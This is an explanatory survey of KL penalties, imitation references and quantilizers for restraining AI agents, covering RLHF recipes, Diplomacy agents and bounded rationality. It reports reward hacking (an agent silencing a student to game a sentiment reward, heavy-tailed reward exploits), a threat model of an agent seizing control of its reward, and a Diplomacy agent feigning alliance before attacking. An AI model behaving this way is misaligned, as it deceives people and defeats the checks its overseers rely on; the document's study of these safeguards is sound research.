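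Shah and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The correct version did better than the others on both mathematics and other tasks.

### Training with and without the penalty

Recent recipes differ on whether to use a reference. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, keeps a frozen reference and sets β to 0.1. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for catalytic materials, keeps its fine-tuned model as the reference to prevent language degradation, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs". *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics questions, drops both the penalty and the reference because two models did not fit in the memory of its two graphics processors.

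Others drop the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning, and Dymetman cites two such papers from 2025. Their case is strongest where a program checks the answers. A correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct however unusual the text before it, so there is less need to keep the model's outputs within the range where a learned reward model is reliable.

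*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) supports the idea that the penalty mainly makes up for a bad reward. Training with a KL penalty gave much better results than training without one when the reward model was ordinary, but worse results when the reward model had learned to give cautious scores.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when the KL penalty was removed from GRPO on tasks with a reward only at the end, the error rose during training instead of falling. This doesn't show that the reference should be a base model, because the experiments had no base model and used a snapshot of the model that had just produced the training data. Shah and colleagues likewise found that a penalty can stabilize training on answers from an out-of-date version of the model. A penalty can therefore be useful for stability even if nobody trusts the reference's behaviour.

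A recipe with a penalty may also set β so low that the penalty hardly matters. At a β of 0.001, for example, a reward of 1 for a correct answer offsets the penalty for 1,000 nats of departure from the reference.

Dymetman shows that a low β can also narrow the range of a model's answers. In theory, a model trained with a low β keeps the correct answers in exactly the base model's proportions. A real network usually cannot do this, so training must settle for an approximation. In Dymetman's example, three of five possible answers are correct. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps the base model's proportions. A second is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The second candidate's KL divergence from the base model is 1.22 nats, against 0.44 for the first, but training still favors it when β is below 0.064.

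### Close to the imitator, far from the person

A base model has learned to imitate people, and designers who use it as a reference usually hope to keep the agent close to how those people would behave. Cohen and colleagues argue that designers cannot rely on a KL penalty for this.

Their argument starts with an action that the person never takes. An agent can then be very close to an imitator and still infinitely far from the person, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. For ordinary distances, that rule guarantees that two towns within 10 km of a third are within 20 km of each other. The gap can be large even if the person does occasionally take the action. If the person takes it once in a million times, the imitator 1% of the time and the agent half the time, the agent's divergence is 1.61 nats from the imitator but 6.21 from the person.

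Cohen and colleagues' main result is that even an ideal imitator has to make errors like this overestimate in new situations. They study Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every program that could have produced the person's actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple explanations count for more, and programs gain weight when they predict the actions well. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

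Suppose such an imitator has learned from ten years of the water-tank operators' work, and the power now fails for the first time. One program in the mixture predicts that the operators will carry on as usual. Another makes the same predictions until the first power failure, and from then on predicts whatever actions maximise the agent's reward, so the ten years of data cannot distinguish them. The second program is longer only by the instructions needed to recognise a power failure and maximise the reward, so it keeps some of the weight.

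### Why a near-optimal policy is cheap

Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. U is the agent's utility function, and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any value v below the best achievable, some policy is worth more than v and has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ ln 2 nats, where

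Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The proof has five steps:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy worth more than v and then follows it.
2. For every program s in the mixture, construct a partner s′ that behaves like s until E happens and then runs the program from step 1. This adds at most Δ bits.
3. The starting weight of s′ is at least 2^−Δ times that of s. Because E had never happened before, the two have made identical predictions, so this ratio has not changed.
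4. Every program has a partner, so the partners together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives every future course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between them can never exceed Δ ln 2.

This limit covers all of the agent's remaining steps together. If Δ is 300 bits, an agent can pursue its reward for a million steps using 208 nats of control in total, or about 0.0002 nats per step.

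More training data barely helps. The amount of data does not appear in the bound, and affects it only because more data includes more simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. But there is always a simple event still to come, such as reaching the billionth step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can also keep its whole budget for such an event by copying the imitator until it occurs.

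The result implies a danger only if near-maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could seize control of its reward and keep it at the maximum. A program that adds up rewards is very short, so K(U) is small for such an agent.

The theorem also doesn't rule out that a very strict penalty could work. A lifetime budget of 20 nats is 29 bits, probably too few to specify a search program, so the proof does not show that an agent could get around the penalty. But a budget that small would also let an agent improve only a little on the imitator over a lifetime of ordinary work.

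### A teacher that says nothing

Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a real language model. They used the open base model Mixtral-8x7B to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained an agent to write the teacher's part, with Mixtral as its reference. After each student reply, a small sentiment model gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

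A fixed KL penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. The experimenters instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode, and gradually raised this budget to 10 or 20 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many empty turns fit into one episode because they are so short. Silence was improbable at first, so the agents used much of their budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. An agent with 20 nats could also switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. An agent with 10 nats did not have enough budget for this, and it only partly succeeded in silencing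 the student.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first of each pair.

| Pair | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does only once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from the people whose text trained Mixtral than from Mixtral itself.

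The experiment shows that an agent can, with little control, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, though here the behaviour was only a teacher being rude. It does not confirm that near-optimal behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem requires. Silence was probably the best strategy here, but it is simple for reasons unrelated to being the best. The experiment also did not test whether an unprecedented event reduces the control needed for the switch.

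### Total budgets and charges per token

When an agent is charged only once, for changing course, a low average charge per token does little to keep it close to normal conversation. Cohen and colleagues retrained their agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the allowance per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the episode came after the change of course.

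Some recipes nevertheless average the penalty over the length of the answer, as *CatalyticMLLM* does. A switch that adds 10 nats to the total penalty then adds 0.1 to the average in an answer of 100 tokens and only 0.01 in an answer of 1,000. A model that writes longer answers is therefore penalized less for the same switch.

### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the KL penalty but change the reference. Their *pessimistic* imitator considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two models of the tank operators remain plausible:

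| | Leave valve shut | Open valve | Open spillway | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.70, so with the remaining probability of 0.30 the imitator asks a person what to do. An agent with this reference can likewise decline to act.

To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so

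KL(agent||pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent||person).

An agent that stays within a budget relative to the imitator then also stays within that budget relative to the person. In particular, the agent can never do anything the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The agent asks for help less often as it learns. The sum, over all time, of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite. This limit still allows a lot of questions. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

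The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, or even a good approximation for a language model. Training several models and taking the lowest of their probabilities would be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same possibility. Nobody knows the true model's starting weight either, so a cautious designer would have to set α very low, which would keep more models on the list and lead to more questions.

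*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the same open-mindedness to restrain an agent without a KL penalty. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a reward of −L as possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new, and it cannot rule out that an unprecedented event will bring −L from then on. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below.

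Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if an event E takes K(E) bits to describe, and L is at least 2^(K(E)+C) for some constant C, the agent's own optimization never triggers E before a mentor does. Each extra bit therefore doubles the L required. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor, while calling on mentors for a shrinking share of its time. But this agent is impossible to compute too, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, and it might build a successor without the handcuffs.

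### When the reward has extreme errors

Even if the base model were a perfect imitator, a policy with a small KL divergence from it could still exploit the reward heavily. Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and consider the case where the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

An agent can then collect an enormous reward on rare occasions and behave like the reference the rest of the time. If it earns a reward above t with probability 10/t, its average reward rises by at least about 10, whatever the value of t. The table gives the KL divergence for a heavy-tailed reference, where the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², and for one that is not heavy-tailed, where the chance is e⁻ᵗ.

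| Threshold t | Agent's chance of exceeding it | Cost, heavy tail (nats) | Cost, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL penalty shrinks towards zero as the agent aims for rarer and more extreme rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true utility is not heavy-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change it, so the whole gain comes from the error. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The proof applies to KL divergence in general, so penalizing visited states instead of actions would not help.

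Training may not find these policies, even though they exist. With a heavy-tailed reward, the tilted distribution does not exist because the average of exp(reward/β) is infinite, and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues expect that under an ordinary KL penalty, both reward and divergence would probably keep growing, which might still bring real gains. They are more worried about a fixed limit on KL, where an agent can get more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its other answers get worse.

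If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, true utility grows without limit as β falls to zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

They tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random tokens, and also tested the larger one on text from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore does not seem to be a problem with these models, though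 light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are independent of utility, and future reward models may differ.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergences of order above 1, which penalize large probability ratios more heavily. The best policy then multiplies each answer's reference probability by a power of the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold, instead of by an exponential of the reward. With order 2, where the divergence is the logarithm of 1 + χ², an answer that exceeds the threshold by twice as much has its reference probability multiplied by twice as much. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the measured reward can rise, even for some heavy-tailed rewards. However, its assumptions exclude tails as heavy as 1/t². A limit on measured reward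 also does not guarantee any true improvement.

In their experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as a proxy for people's true preferences. They too found that ordinary reward models looked light-tailed, so they created extreme values by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the reward used in training kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off.

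## Human behaviour as the reference

A base model usually stands in for people, but a designer can also build the reference from records of people doing the task itself.

One argument for charging departures from human behaviour is that people have tried familiar actions many times, so we know roughly what can go wrong, and rules and habits have developed to limit the damage. The other argument is that people plan around what they expect others to do. An unusual manoeuvre can be safe in itself and still cause a crash because another driver didn't expect it.

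Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested the second argument. They trained a driving policy in a simulator where every vehicle ran the same policy, with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. That reward would allow driving on the wrong side if all the other cars did too. They then trained a second policy with an added KL penalty for departing from a model fitted to 30 minutes of human driving. The share of runs in which the policy was at fault for a collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7% when tested among replayed recordings of real traffic.

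The human reference improved only some measures. The policy left the road more often with it (1.4% of runs against 0.6%), and the overall success rate stayed at about 97%. The recorded drivers could not react to the policy. The penalty was KL(human||agent), which reverses the order used in a control cost, so it mainly discouraged the policy from dropping things that people do.

### Which people?

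Suppose the shop has 20 clerks, one of whom always issues a refund while the others never do. In a reference that pools all 20, a refund has a probability of 5% and a control cost of 3.00 nats. If the reference is a single clerk, the control cost of a refund is zero if that clerk always issues one and infinite if that clerk never does.

Pooling also loses each person's consistency. Ten refunds in a row are charged 30 nats if the reference draws a new clerk for every complaint, but only 3 nats if it draws one clerk for the whole shift.

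Individual chess players differ enough that work cited in *Chessformer* (2026) reliably identified them from a few games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) points out that models of players at a given skill level fail to reproduce the style of particular champions.

A model trained to imitate human behaviour may not match the skill of the people it imitates. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a set of chess networks that each imitate players within a narrow band of ratings. The weakest Maia models can outplay the people they imitate, because individual players' odd mistakes average out. The strongest is clearly weaker than the players it imitates, except in very fast games, because good players think ahead when they have time and a network that only imitates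 their moves doesn't. The reference therefore depends on the conditions under which the behaviour was recorded, such as how long the players had to think, as well as on who was recorded.

The date of the human play used as the reference matters too. *Matilda* (2026) guides its search with a frozen model of human play that takes a rank and a year as inputs. Poker shows why the year might be needed. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), professionals used to bet at most about one and a half times the pot and associated larger bets with bad players. In 2017 the program Libratus beat them while sometimes betting around $10,000 into a pot of $100, and these "overbets" then became much more popular in high-stakes games. A reference recorded before 2017 would charge heavily for a bet that experts now make.

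### Quantilizers

Instead of charging for unusual actions, a quantilizer limits how much likelier any action can become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The agent chooses in four steps:

1. Take the distribution D of actions that people would choose.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
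3. Keep the highest-ranked actions until they make up a fraction q of D's probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in the same proportions as in D.

A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best tenth of what people do. When q is 1, the agent copies people, and as q approaches zero, it takes the best action that people ever take.

Let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of action a. Above the cut-off, Q(a) equals D(a)/q, because the agent has divided the surviving probabilities by their total. An action that straddles the cut-off gets less than that, and everything below gets zero. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let h(a) be the harm an action does, which may be unknown but is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up gives

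Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a).

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much expected harm as the people it is based on. The designer only needs to know that ten times people's average harm would be acceptable, not which actions are harmful.

No other agent with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility than the quantilizer. Suppose people's average harm is k and all of it comes from one action a, so that h(a) = k/D(a). An agent that takes a with probability S(a) then does expected harm of k × S(a)/D(a). A designer who doesn't know which action is harmful can keep expected harm to at most k/q only by making no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is for people. Under that limit, an agent maximizes expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as allowed, starting from the top, as the quantilizer does.

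The limit also covers delegation. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a second agent that maximises without restraint, but a quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely do.

### The cap compared with a KL cost

A 0.1-quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is under human behaviour, so its KL divergence from human behaviour is at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats. But a KL limit of 2.30 nats does not imply the tenfold limit, because an agent under that KL limit can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 20%, while a 0.1-quantilizer can raise it only to one in 100,000.

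*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates another difference with an example. A system produces a good output 49% of the time, a fair one 49% and a hack 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores under a faulty reward are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The table applies both methods to these numbers. The last column shows how often the agent would choose the hack if its score were 10 instead of 0.64.

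| Method | Good | Fair | Hack | Average true quality | Hack, if scored 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 2% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 | 4% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 20% |
| KL cost, β = 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 | over 99% |
| KL cost, β = 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 | over 99% |
| Maximiser | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 | 100% |

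The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so a greatly inflated score does no more damage than a slightly inflated one. The KL agent uses the size of the scores, which helps when the hack's advantage is tiny, as it is here, but is disastrous when the advantage is large.

A designer can get much of the cap's protection from a KL penalty by first replacing each reward with its percentile among the reference's outputs. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) does this for language models. A β of 0.1 then raises the probability of only the top 23% of outputs, a β of 0.01 the top 5%, and a β of 0.001 the top 1%. Because percentiles run from 0 to 1, no output becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as under the reference, so a β of 0.1 gives roughly the same cap as a 0.1-quantilizer.

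### When quantilization helps

The harm bound assumes that human behaviour has no hidden benefits. Suppose the 90% of human actions ranked lowest by the reward each bring a benefit of 100 that the reward leaves out, and the top 10% each do hidden harm of 900. On average the benefits and harms cancel, so people seem harmless. A 0.1-quantilizer discards every beneficial action and does harm of 900 each time.

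Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the hidden benefits have an upper limit, a quantilizer still has the best worst-case guarantee of any method, though a weaker one than before. If the benefits are unlimited but the harm is limited, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has the best worst-case guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation guarantees anything.

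Carey then tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. Each quantilizer was a network trained to imitate the human runs that scored highest on the faulty reward.

| Task | Faulty reward | What the designer wanted | Human runs | Quantilizers against plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reaching the goal quickly | 901 | Somewhat worse |
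| Hopper | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

Agents trained by reinforcement learning exploited the faulty reward in all three tasks. The hopping robot, for instance, leaned forward until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than these agents in every task, but they clearly improved on copying people only in Hopper. The theory did not predict this pattern, because the harm bound applied only in pinball. Carey notes that the networks only approximate a true quantilizer and learn from a sample of human behaviour. A small q makes that sample even smaller, since the best 1% of 380 pinball games is about four. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant calls training a quantilizer an open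 problem.

### Diplomacy and piKL

The best-known experiments with a KL penalty against human behaviour come from the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, reveal their moves simultaneously, and can't get far without allies. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from the moves.

Jacob and colleagues introduced a search method called piKL for this game. On each turn, a network that imitates people proposes up to 30 likely actions for every player. The program then simulates the turn many times. In each round, every player shifts towards the actions that have worked best against the others so far, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the human reference. The penalty applies to the simulated opponents as well as to the agent, so the agent plans for opponents who behave roughly like people.

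The evaluation measured how often the method's top choice matched real players' orders in 226 held-out validation games. It also included 700 games per setting against six copies of the imitating network.

| Penalty weight β | Predicting people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (pure imitation) | Accurate | Low |
| 0.1 | As accurate as imitation | 1.4 times that of imitation |
| 0.001 | About 6% better than with no penalty | About 5% better than with no penalty |
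| 0 (no penalty) | Poor | High |

A small penalty improved the predictions and also modestly raised the score, presumably because it gave the agent a better idea of its opponents. In a mixed pool of eight programs, several of which imitated people, piKL averaged 32.9% of the points and a similar search without the penalty averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested a successor called Diplodocus against people. Its search assumed that players' penalty weights varied from 0.0001 to 0.1, to represent differences in how closely people stick to custom. The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, with one program and six humans in each game. Two versions of Diplodocus came first and third of 43 ranked players, with average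 scores of 27% and 26%. A program trained without human data came 32nd with 13%, slightly below an equal share. Each program played only 50 games and the scores have error margins of about 4 points, so the results do not establish that Diplodocus was better than the best humans.

The tournament is weaker evidence about restraint. Diplodocus chose its own moves with a β of 0.0001 on every turn but the first, and at that value one extra percentage point of score outweighs 100 nats of departure from human play. The reference mainly helped it predict other people. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player whom *AI Finds A Way* quotes at length, describes the agent playing Germany as a naval power and, in another game, abandoning all of England to attack elsewhere. Experienced players avoid such gambles because they prefer consistent results.

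Zijlstra also recalls a game in which Diplodocus made supportive moves that served no tactical purpose. He read them as an offer of alliance and lowered his guard, and Diplodocus attacked. This complicates the argument from predictability, because an agent whose signals people understand can also deceive them more easily.

The method has since spread. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted it to the cooperative card game Hanabi. Their agent did better than human experts when paired with strangers of mixed ability. Meta's Cicero, which negotiated in English, used a version of piKL to plan its moves. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on targets computed with piKL and beat Cicero at no-press Diplomacy using 1.5% as much training data. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) instead provides software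 that lets any language model play the full game without training it on human games first. The driving experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues applies the same principle outside board games.

### Hard cases

A very accurate model of one person, used as the reference, leaves an agent almost no choice. If the model assigns 99.9% probability to one action by a clerk, a 0.1-quantilizer takes that action at least 99% of the time. The spread in such a reference comes from the model's uncertainty, so improving the model tightens the constraint. One remedy is to average the person's predicted choices over small changes in circumstances, such as the order of the options or what the person has just read. People often miss a good plan because it didn't occur to them, and these changes would bring more plans to mind. But the average should leave out changes that affect which choice is right, such as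 a change in temperature when the person is deciding whether to wear a coat.

People also do harm, and the bound only limits the agent's harm to a multiple of theirs. Suppose one sales pitch in 1,000 is fraudulent and the fraudulent pitches sell best. A 0.01-quantilizer that ranks pitches by sales will commit fraud 10% of the time. The designer can delete known frauds from the records, but undetected ones will remain. Deleting frauds also makes the reference describe what the designer approves of instead of what people do. For anything the designer has not judged, the assurance still depends on how well the people in the records behaved.

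Human behaviour is a more limited reference when the task is beyond human ability. If people's chance of finding a certain cure is one in a billion, a quantilizer needs a q of two in a billion to succeed half the time. The bound then allows up to 500 million times the harm expected from human behaviour. A KL cost has the same difficulty, because an agent allowed the 20 or so nats of divergence needed to find the cure could also cause an equally improbable disaster. MIRI describes one response, from Taylor, that requires low impact only within a specified domain. This helps if the designer can say in advance where the dangerous effects would occur.

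Another response is to divide the task into steps that people can do, but ordinary steps can add up to an extraordinary result. A trader who buys a few shares every morning does nothing unusual on any one day, but may control the company by the end of the year. An agent that picks from the better half of human actions at each of 100 steps can make a sequence of actions 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times more likely than it would be for a person. To keep the total factor at 10, the agent could discard only the worst 2.3% of human actions at each step, which is barely different from imitation. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

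The designer can instead rank whole plans and sample from the best tenth, which restores the original bound. Carey defines the problem this way, treating an entire policy as one action. But this requires knowing how likely people are to carry out each complete plan, and records of separate decisions don't contain that, as the 20 clerks show. The designer could also cap how often the agent visits each state, relative to how often people do. Those frequencies are easier to estimate, and the cap limits any harm that depends only on the states visited. It would catch the trader if the state included the size of the shareholding, but not if it recorded only each day's purchase.

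## The agent's own default policy as the reference

The reference can also be an agent's own habits, or default policy. The control cost then represents the effort of deliberating, and β describes how little time, memory or attention the agent has, rather than a safety margin that a designer picks.

### Deliberation as search

In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) start from the physics of compressing a gas. Squeezing it into a fraction p of its volume takes work proportional to −ln p, and they argue that any physical system does similar work when it narrows down a set of possibilities.

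Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe the same work as a search. The agent draws candidate actions at random from its default policy until one meets its target. If a single draw succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p draws on average. They assume three things about its cost:

1. The cost depends only on p and varies continuously with it.
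2. Costs add up over stages. Narrowing the options to a tenth, and then to a tenth of those, costs as much as narrowing them to a hundredth at once.
3. A less likely target costs more.

Only −β ln p, with β positive, satisfies all three, because the logarithm turns products into sums.

KL divergence enters because the agent doesn't know in advance which action it will settle on. Let h(a) be the probability that the agent accepts action a after drawing it, and let h be the probability that it accepts whatever it draws. By Bayes' rule, the agent ends up taking a with probability π(a) = π₀(a)h(a)/h. Rearranging, taking logarithms and averaging over the agent's choices gives

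−β ln h = −β Σ π(a) ln h(a) + β KL(π||π₀).

The left side is the total cost of deliberating. Ortega and colleagues define the utility of an action as β ln h(a) plus a constant, so actions the agent accepts more readily have higher utility. For given utilities, the tilted default minimises the right side and so maximises expected utility minus β times the KL divergence. The axioms therefore support the logarithm more firmly than the whole formula. Anyone who thinks rewards exist independently of what the agent tends to accept needs a further reason to expect the two to match.

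In the algorithm that comes with this account, the agent draws an action from its default and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the action's reward and r_max is the highest reward available. Otherwise it draws again. Its choices follow the tilted distribution exactly, although it never compares all the options. Suppose the shop's clerk handles complaints this way, with the earlier rewards of 0 for silence, 1 for a reply and 2 for a refund. The clerk considers 2.7 candidates on average when β is 1 and 20 when β is 0.1. The average rises to 20 because the clerk then almost always holds out for a refund, and only one draw in 20 is a refund.

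The charge grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws the search needs. If the default policy takes an action once in a million times, finding that action takes about a million draws, but the charge is only 13.8 nats. The number of draws seems a better measure of effort for an agent that examines candidates one at a time. The logarithm is easier to defend for an agent that can examine many at once, which this algorithm allows.

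An agent with no resources (infinite β) accepts its first candidate, so it follows its default policy and its expected reward is the default's average, which is 0.95 for the clerk. An agent with unlimited resources (β of zero) rejects candidates until it gets the best action, which is worth 2. When β is 1, the clerk's decision is worth 1.02 after subtracting the penalty for deliberating.

Ortega and colleagues suppose that the agent pursues reward until it runs out of resources at some unforeseen point. To an outside observer, it then looks as if the agent had been maximising reward minus a cost. This avoids a regress. If the agent itself weighed the cost when deciding how hard to think, the weighing would also take thought, which has a cost of its own, and so on without end.

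Divergences other than KL can also measure the effort of deliberation. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, treats KL as one case among many and shows in simulations how an observer can infer an agent's cost function from its responses to altered losses. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) objects that KL can be infinite even for a policy that looks close to the default, and proposes the Wasserstein (earth-mover) distance instead. An infinite penalty may suit a forbidden action, but it is an odd measure of effort, since someone who has never used the back stairs can still decide to use them. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) keeps KL and assumes a default that gives every action some probability.

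### The cheapest default

An agent meets many situations, and a default that suits one may be expensive in another. Let P(s) be the probability of situation s, and let m(a) = Σ P(s) π(a|s) be the agent's average behaviour over all of them. For any default π₀, ln(π/π₀) = ln(π/m) + ln(m/π₀). Averaging over situations and actions gives

Σ P(s) KL(π(·|s)||π₀) = Σ P(s) KL(π(·|s)||m) + KL(m||π₀).

Only the last term contains the default, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π₀ equals m. The default that gives an agent the lowest charge is therefore its own average behaviour. The term that remains is the *mutual information* between situation and action, which measures how much an observer who saw the action would learn about the situation. An agent with this default is charged only for making its behaviour depend on its situation. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) uses KL from a given default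 as the charge for a single decision and mutual information as the charge for many.

Changing the default also changes the best policy, which changes the average again. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, solve for both by alternating two steps. They reweight the current default toward actions with higher rewards in each situation, then replace the default with the average of the resulting policies. The process converges to the optimum if the first default gives positive probability to every action used in the optimal solution.

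Suppose 75% of the shop's complaints are routine and deserve a reply, and the other 25% are serious and deserve a refund. The right action earns a reward of 1, and the wrong one earns 0. The table shows the solution for four values of β.

| β | Default probability of a reply | Replies to routine complaints | Refunds for serious complaints | Average cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76% | 99% | 95% | 0.47 |
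| 0.5 | 83% | 97% | 61% | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 93% | 98% | 22% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

As the penalty on thinking increases, the agent neglects the serious complaints first. Once β exceeds 0.91, it sends everyone the standard reply and incurs no penalty.

With a uniform default and β at 0.5, an agent would choose correctly 88% of the time for both kinds of complaint, and its policy would diverge from the default by an average of 0.33 nats. With the default that minimizes this divergence, the average falls to 0.20 nats. The agent still chooses correctly 88% of the time overall, but it mishandles 3% of routine complaints and 39% of serious ones. The divergence is lower because the mistakes shift to serious complaints, which are rarer. A reward that counted a neglected serious complaint as worse than an unnecessary refund would change these figures, but the agent would still diverge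 less from its default by being wrong in rare situations than in common ones.

The default that requires the least control can even be an action that is never the best one. In an example from Genewein and Braun, each of two equally common tasks has its own ideal action, worth 1 in that task and 0 in the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 in both. The agent mostly uses the ideal actions when β is well below about 0.55, and always takes the compromise when β is above that. So an agent that can adjust its default still does fairly well with no resources for deliberation, whereas an agent with a fixed default must follow it even if it is bad.

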